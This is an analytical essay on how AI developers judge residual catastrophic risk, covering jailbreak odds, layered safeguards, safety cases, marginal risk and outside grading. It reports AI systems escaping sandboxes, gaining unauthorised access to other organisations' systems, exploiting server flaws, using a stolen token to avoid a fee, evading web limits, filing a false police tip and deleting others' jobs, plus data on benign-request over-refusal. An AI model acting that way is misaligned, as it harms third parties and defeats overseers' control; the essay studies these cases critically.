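1 − 0.9915¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57, or 57%.

If 8.5% of attempts get through, the attacker has about even odds after only eight.

One success may not be enough, though. Suppose a would-be weapon maker needs help with five steps and makes 100 attempts at each, which gives him a 57% chance of success per step. If he has to find a new jailbreak for each step, his chance of getting all five answers is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. If the first jailbreak he finds works for every step, he needs only one success in 500 attempts, and his chance rises to nearly 99%. This is a good reason for OpenAI to focus so much effort on reusable jailbreaks.

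SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which one layer of safeguards failed. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. With the full production safeguards on, the system still blocked every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers.

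A test of the complete system would have shown 100% both before and after the repair, so developers need to test each layer separately as well. SecureBio notes that classifiers can be bypassed, or switched off for trusted users, so the missing refusals could also have mattered in practice.

### What monitoring and bans change

The 57% figure applies only if nobody stops the attacker before his hundredth attempt. If OpenAI closed his account after ten attempts, his chance of success from that account would be about 8%. He would need ten accounts to make all 100 attempts, and identity checks would make each new one harder to get. Bans therefore add protection even if the model's refusals don't improve.

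Reviewing conversations and closing accounts works better against some harms than others. A novice trying to grow a pathogen would probably need help for weeks, which gives reviewers time to notice him even if several answers have already got through. Someone who wants a working exploit may need only one successful session, and he keeps the exploit even if his account is closed afterwards. For cyberattacks, developers therefore have more reason to block answers as the model produces them, and to watch risky accounts before their users succeed.

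### The cost to legitimate users

Every safeguard blocks some harmless work. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol, so it refused almost five times as many.

Because harmful requests are so rare, it is easy to underestimate how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks for each harmful one. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous and the BioTIER rates applied to all biology requests, Astra would block more than 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stopped. The real ratio may be very different, since test questions are not typical of what people ask.

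Other developers face the same problem. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only model in the comparison to score above 50% on both halves of a test by the company LatchBio. One half measured refusal of disguised and hazardous tasks, and the other measured completion of routine biology work.

The drawbacks of the cybersecurity safeguards fall mostly on defenders who haven't joined Daybreak, since Astra will complete hardly any of the proof-of-concept exploits they request. OpenAI said before the launch that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intends. The misalignment monitor can also interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

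These drawbacks seem acceptable for abilities that could help kill thousands of people, provided that legitimate users can get access without a long wait. The case for restricting ordinary security work is weaker because open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks. A criminal whom Astra refuses can soon use another model, and a defender still waiting for approval may face him with a worse tool. Biologists have fewer ways around the restrictions, which protect them as well as everyone else. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, says in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that having chatbots refuse restricted questions is "frustrating", but "the right thing to do".

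## How do developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Safeguards that stop most attacks still leave some risk, and the developer has to decide whether that risk is small enough to release the model. None of the three leading American developers has published a numerical threshold for this decision. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, Google asks whether the residual risk is acceptable, and Anthropic describes the overall risk in words such as "low".

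### Three standards without numbers

For a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the harm pathways and the safeguards chosen for them and assesses the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who also review the capability tests, considers this together with the threat model and what other developers' models already make possible. OpenAI gives the group three possible findings:

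- it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends release;
- it needs more evidence about how well the safeguards work;
- the safeguards fall short, and it recommends better ones or a different kind of release.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to mean much, since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. The complaint is fair, because one person might accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, and both could endorse the wording. The phrase's meaning depends mostly on the minimum scores that OpenAI sets for individual safeguards but doesn't publish.

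Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by weighing how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and how well the mitigations work. "Acceptable" is as vague as "sufficiently", but for a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, so its staff have to write down why they think the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in each category. Readers can follow these ratings over time. For example, the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. But readers can't tell what rating would make the company stop. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly after the increase.

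### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Under the framework, a committee of the board can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

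One argument for this arrangement is that a release has benefits as well as risks, and a group that took the blame for accidents but got no credit for useful products would have little reason to approve anything. But the chief executive also has to bring in money, and the skills that make Astra dangerous are largely the ones OpenAI wants to sell. On the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical revenue stream.

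Deadlines add to the pressure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

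There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI still has the team that does the work underlying these decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write them too, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

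A safety case starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For Astra, the main claim might be that criminals can't use the model to break into well-protected systems. To support it, OpenAI would have to show that the model usually refuses such requests, that classifiers catch most of what it doesn't refuse, that stolen accounts don't stay open for long, and that nobody can copy the weights. A critic could then focus on the weakest claim, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment.

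OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

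The guidelines also change who can stop a training run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and estimate the risk separately in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

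These vetoes are stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has, but they apply to training, not release. OpenAI was still introducing the rules internally when it published them.

Dissent reports will only help if their writers feel free to disagree. That autumn OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and two other safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but even a justified dismissal could make staff afraid to speak if they don't know what the rules are.

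A safety case can show that a risk is probably below some level, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

### How aviation chose a number

Aviation regulators did choose one, and they reached their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by simple arithmetic. Serious accidents had historically happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

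1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

They allow less severe failures to happen more often. For example, a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few of the people on board can happen up to once in ten million hours.

Suppose a government tried the same thing with AI. It might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and divide this equally among ten developers, each with five pathways to catastrophe. Each pathway would then have a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year. Anthropic's rough estimates for new biological and chemical weapons, converted to a yearly figure, run from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500, or from a quarter of the limit to 100 times the limit.

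This uncertainty is probably the main reason developers don't state a limit. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of flights and on parts that fail at fairly predictable rates, but AI developers release new models every few months, and some of the harms depend on people who look for weaknesses. Analysts under pressure could also adjust their assumptions until the estimated risk fell below the limit, and the result would look more scientific than it was.

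Developers may also avoid publishing a limit on acceptable risk out of self-interest, because a company that then estimated a risk above its limit would have to stop or explain itself in public. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it already estimates the probability and severity of several risks, so it could publish the highest probability it would accept, even if its estimates were rough.

The best argument for estimating risk numerically is that small risks add up. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, each could reasonably call its own risk low, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be nearly 10%. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of AI catastrophe, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a list of worrying scenarios will always be incomplete. It says developers should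 estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This test is hard to apply because the developer collects much of the benefit while everyone shares the risk. But MIRI is right that nobody can judge the total risk by looking at one model or one pathway at a time.

A strict numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe would be premature, since the result would depend on which estimate the developer chose. Developers could still publish their estimates, use the high end when deciding, and set firm limits for whatever they can measure. OpenAI has one such rule for its internal monitoring. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Outsiders with access to the records could check whether staff had followed that rule,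 which they can't do with a standard like "sufficiently minimize".

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose criminals can already download a model that is good at hacking, and a developer is about to release another that is equally good. Criminals might use the new model for thefts worth $40 million a year. If they would have committed $35 million of those thefts with the old model, the marginal risk is only $5 million. A developer that ignored marginal risk might heavily restrict defenders while doing little to stop criminals.

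OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It then has to meet three conditions:

- lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
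- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

Each developer could try to excuse its own weak safeguards by citing the others. The table below gives invented figures for the yearly harm from two equally capable models.

| | Developer B has weak safeguards | Developer B has strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A has weak safeguards | $100 million | $90 million |
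| Developer A has strong safeguards | $90 million | $10 million |

If developer B's safeguards are weak, developer A can prevent only $10 million of harm by strengthening its own, because most criminals would switch to B. The same is true for B if A's safeguards are weak. Each could accurately report a marginal risk of only $10 million, but they could prevent $90 million of harm if both strengthened their safeguards.

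If two companies both followed OpenAI's third condition, they couldn't keep undercutting each other's safeguards, because each would have to stay "more protective" than the other. If every developer followed it, none would lower its safeguards first. But one careless developer could let all the others lower their safeguards almost to its level. The condition hardly constrains OpenAI when the other model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's safeguards. And since open models have recently been only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, OpenAI might soon have grounds to lower its safeguards for almost any model.

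The decision therefore rests mostly on the first condition, and the result depends on the baseline used to measure the increase in risk. If ten developers each decided in turn that a 3% increase in risk wasn't meaningful, together they would raise the risk by about a third. OpenAI guards against this drift when it rates biological capabilities by comparing them with the tools of 2021. But when it considers lowering its safeguards, it compares the risk with that of a world its rivals have already made more dangerous. A fixed baseline would be better here too.

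So the objection is partly right, although the duty to announce any change would at least let outsiders challenge it. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. Something like this is probably necessary, because neither developer in the example can reduce the harm to $10 million alone.

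### From the first doubts about Astra to its release

OpenAI first paused training before it suspected that Astra was Critical. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

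On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold. It said that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, and that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the framework dated back to 2023, and that OpenAI presented the changes as more than a reaction to the breach.

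On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. It had held the run back until it set higher safety and security standards for the training environment. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. One of its arguments was that even the weaker safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, according to tests it ran afterwards. This is only moderately reassuring, because safeguards can't help when staff have a reason to switch them off, and OpenAI had left these off at the time to measure the models' full ability.

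OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching misconduct. OpenAI evidently thought Astra's better behaviour mattered more than the added difficulty of monitoring it.

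Korbak and colleagues argue for a stricter rule: as long as developers rely on monitoring for safety, they shouldn't make changes that leave models harder to monitor. This rule would sometimes hold back a model that behaves better than its predecessor. But when monitoring gets worse, a developer has less reason to trust its evidence that behaviour has improved, so I think a loss of monitorability should weigh heavily against release.

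### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

In 2025, OpenAI committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The promised rewrite of its framework was unfinished when Astra came out.

The closest thing to a published standard is a short passage on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, which OpenAI published on September 1, two days before the release. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain misaligned actions that could do significant harm. The passage gives no success rate or response time for judging whether a safeguard meets these aims.

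On a lenient reading, OpenAI kept to the rule. It didn't formally rate Astra Critical until September 1, and by then it had at least described the safeguards it needed. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards while developing models "forecasted to reach" Critical. If the halt applied to those models too, OpenAI broke the rule, because it allowed some work on Astra to continue throughout August and restarted a large training run four days before it published its requirements.

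OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It made a real sacrifice by slowing down, tightened its security and told the public what it was doing. But it announced its requirements on the same day it announced its conclusion that Astra met them, and a standard is most useful when a company publishes it before knowing whether its model will pass.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. If any of those weaknesses were still open on August 28, the restart was riskier than OpenAI realised.

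OpenAI said on September 28 that it was still working on a new framework to codify its training practices. Its news page, *Safety*, lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, and none of their titles announces a new framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It is unclear whether OpenAI means this to replace the older framework. The GPT-6.2 system card, dated November 17, still uses the three categories from 2025, so the older framework probably remains in force alongside the newer rules for training.

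### Anthropic's Model 2

In August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, Anthropic had no plans to release its stronger internal model, Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them, so the lack of a planned release doesn't by itself show that the company judged the model too dangerous. The statement covered only Anthropic's plans at the time, and it is unclear whether they have changed.

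Keeping Model 2 inside the company prevented customers from misusing it. The model could still be stolen, and it could still cause harm through its own behaviour because Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A hidden fault could also affect the company's later models through the code and data Model 2 produced. Anthropic had therefore accepted some risk from Model 2 without releasing it, and the "low" rating for misalignment risk has to cover internal use too.

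The two companies' decisions are hard to rank. OpenAI held back some of its training but then released a Critical model to the public with safeguards. Anthropic withheld its stronger model from the public but continued development and used it in its own research. Anthropic's choice carried less risk of misuse, but it did nothing to slow the automation of AI research and gave outsiders far fewer chances to find faults in Model 2 than they had with Astra.

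## What do these assessments miss, and how can outsiders check them?

Anthropic's rating of Model 2 depends heavily on the company having thought of the right dangers, because the model never faced the scrutiny of a public release. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of every released model. A developer can carefully assess each danger on its list and still misjudge the total risk, and this happened in several ways in 2026.

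### When hacking defeats the other safeguards

Developers assess biology, hacking and misalignment separately, but they rely on many of the same barriers for all three. Keeping biological risk low depends on classifiers that screen the model's answers and on nobody copying the weights. Tests of a model's behaviour depend on a sandbox that keeps it away from real systems. A model good enough at hacking, or a thief using one, could get through these barriers even if the model had learned nothing new about viruses.

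Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a biological catastrophe while its safeguards hold, and a 1 in 100 chance if someone steals the weights. If the chance of theft is 1%, the overall risk is:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

If better hacking tools raise the chance of theft to 10%, the risk becomes:

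0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900.

The biological risk has risen more than fivefold. People who assess cyber risk could easily overlook this, because they mostly count the damage from hacking itself. Biologists would overlook it if they assumed the weights were secure. Google's argument that would-be weapon makers probably couldn't steal a model also gets weaker as capable hacking models spread.

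In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by exploiting flaws in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a new classifier meant to prevent such escapes. It watches for models that aggressively probe their test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access, then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had exploited several misconfigurations.

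A misconfigured sandbox can be as bad as a broken one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

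Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August only because it was gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

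The wider search was thorough, but it came seven months after the January incident. A letter to Anthropic on US Rep. Casar's website points out that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair, since a working monitoring system should detect such incidents without a competitor's disclosure.

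Anthropic's August risk report has three main threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that the list is not exhaustive. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. But hacking can also undermine the safeguards against other threats. Anthropic already accepts this connection in practice, because it raised its misalignment rating in response to cybersecurity incidents.

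Assessments of different risks can also rely on the same evidence. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards during training. Its estimates of how often this happened, as reported by Mowshowitz, include 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that pleases a grader, regardless of what it is actually doing. That would weaken every assessment that depends on reading the reasoning.

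### Eleven months without classifiers

Developers can also overlook a place where their model is running. Anthropic's risk report disclosed that its biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

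The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so staff could find a worrying conversation later only by searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even a novice (CB-1) attacker. If one contractor in 10,000 had wanted to make a weapon, five such people would have had access.

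Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports this, but it relied on Sonnet 5 to flag the right transcripts. An attacker who asked a series of harmless-looking questions might have escaped notice. Short conversations are also less reassuring if an attacker has most of what they need and is stuck on one problem.

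Because of this discovery, the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons raises the February risk rating from "very low" to low. Anthropic admits that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Better tests of the model would not have prevented this error, because nobody had included the platforms in the assessment.

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". In April 2026 an outsider had told it about an earlier issue on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning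 about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

Mowshowitz describes another case from the report, in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents there, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of old instructions. Staff noticed only when the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

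Developers could find more of these gaps by starting with the computers that run their models instead of a list of products. Such a list includes only the deployments someone remembered, but every request to a model uses computing power and leaves some trace. A developer could sample requests at random and check which safeguards ran on each. This wouldn't reveal what a thief did with a stolen copy, but it would probably have exposed the contractor gap within days.

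### Conduct outside the listed scenarios

Even a well-monitored model can do something that none of the developer's scenarios describes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups its examples into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
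- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the model's web access.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let the model run commands on the server. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

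The most publicised case was less technical. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, more than ten weeks later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

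None of this fits well into the eight pathways in Anthropic's August report, which cover much graver acts. Anthropic thinks Haiku was just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Its instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Whoever wrote them had tried to list everything that could go wrong, but hadn't thought to forbid submitting forms.

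Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier hacking incidents. That seems right, but the cases are still useful warnings. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that a model finds a way around a restriction when it should stop. The same behavior that gets a model around a fee today could get a more capable model around a sandbox.

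Mowshowitz has a good argument against relying on fixed lists. Machine learning researchers judge a model on examples they kept out of its training, because good results on familiar examples prove little. He thinks Anthropic's eight pathways would need to be like such a "held out test set" to show much about the company's safety in general. But Anthropic chose the pathways and then worked out how to handle each one, so its answers may be good but are little evidence of how well it would handle a pathway that isn't on the list.

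The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's repairs. The tools it built blocked all the described cases in tests, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. It also decided to switch off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This measure is more convincing because a model without internet access can't send a false tip to any police department, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

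### Harms that are too slow or too small

Some harms never appear on developers' lists because each instance is minor or the damage builds up slowly. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

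Many of these people were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't show that it harmed them. But at this scale, even a small change in a model's behaviour could do great harm. If a new version caused the deaths of one in 500 of these people, about 2,400 would die. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the risk might not qualify for the company's main list, because OpenAI could fix the model once it noticed the problem. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

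Damage to institutions is harder to count. If most pupils at a school let a model write their essays, the school might take years to discover that they can't write, and no test before release would have measured this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, find that such effects are gradually accumulating in employment and education. They recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment for slow harms, and capability thresholds for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse.

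Developers reply that other policies cover these problems. For example, OpenAI announced in its post on sensitive conversations that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

This division of labour is reasonable. A threshold designed for pandemics is poorly suited to deciding how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager, and frequent small corrections probably work better. The weakness is that developers have publicly promised to hold back a model with dangerous biological abilities until safeguards are ready, but have usually made no comparable promise about a model that makes users more dependent on it. Outsiders therefore have little to hold developers to in the second case.

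### What outside graders have found

The most detailed grading of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, the organisation behind the ransomware model described earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

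Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low against a benchmark of what mature industries do after decades of practice. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already do. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Most of the companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and described no process for noticing a new kind of threat. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to take important steps, including pausing development.

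The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They graded written commitments, so a company could score well and still break its promises, or score badly despite doing good work it hasn't publicized. They mostly checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. The benchmark also draws on a proposal by some of SaferAI's staff, and another group might weight the criteria differently. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

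The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on six areas covering 37 indicators. The institute, an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven experts graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

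Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the institute's two-page summary of results by area, the best grade for preparing for existential risk was a D+. For current harms, the area closest to the slow and small harms described above, Anthropic got a B− and xAI and Mistral each got an F.

Panel members criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause if their models came too close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that voluntary safety rules had begun to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable. The Index also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to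 make decisions. It recommended removing OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The Index is already partly out of date because its evidence ends before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's August report and the release of Astra. Small differences in its scores mean little, since seven judges with a different mix of views could easily have put Alibaba Cloud (0.87 on a four-point scale) ahead of Z.ai (0.88).

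The two gradings used different methods but agreed that Anthropic did best, that companies rarely define acceptable risk clearly, and that few independent people can overrule management. Both depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that says nothing about its failures loses marks for secrecy, but readers never learn what went wrong. Anthropic's disclosures make it look unusually accident-prone, but The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those rivals had the same gaps.

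### Testing models and reviewing reports

Outsiders can learn more by testing models themselves. Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework, runs a monitoring platform that puts models from Chinese, American and European developers through the same tests, which cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Readers can therefore compare developers and follow trends, which they can't do with system cards that each use different tests. This monitoring also works for companies that publish very little. The Index found that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no full safety framework, but anyone can test the models they release.

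Outside testers usually have only the access a customer has. They can measure how well the product refuses, but without a version that doesn't refuse, they may underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do. They can't test a model like Model 2 at all. A monitor that checks for four categories of harm will probably miss a fifth, just as a developer would.

Reviewers who work with a developer can see more. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research, it had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to say where its conclusions depended on private evidence. The later review of the August report's misalignment section was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, as they explain in *Review of the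 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

Outside review can help even before the reviewer starts reading, because people look more carefully at records they are about to hand to someone else. For example, Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

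Redaction limits what the wider public can check. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code and asked it to review the misalignment section. In its 24-minute review, the model described the section as largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had withheld an entire incident, which it rated among the most informative about alignment. It suggested that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair, according to The Next Web.

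A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but readers can at least learn from its objection that something important is missing. They still can't judge whether the incident supports a "low" rating, and other developers can't check their own systems for the same fault. Companies do have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, which is partly why Anthropic left out the names of the affected websites.

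A sensible compromise is for an outsider to read everything and then say publicly whether the hidden parts would change a reader's conclusion. The outsider must be free to say that they would, so Anthropic's right of veto matters even though the company didn't use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission, could have ordered an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time of publication.

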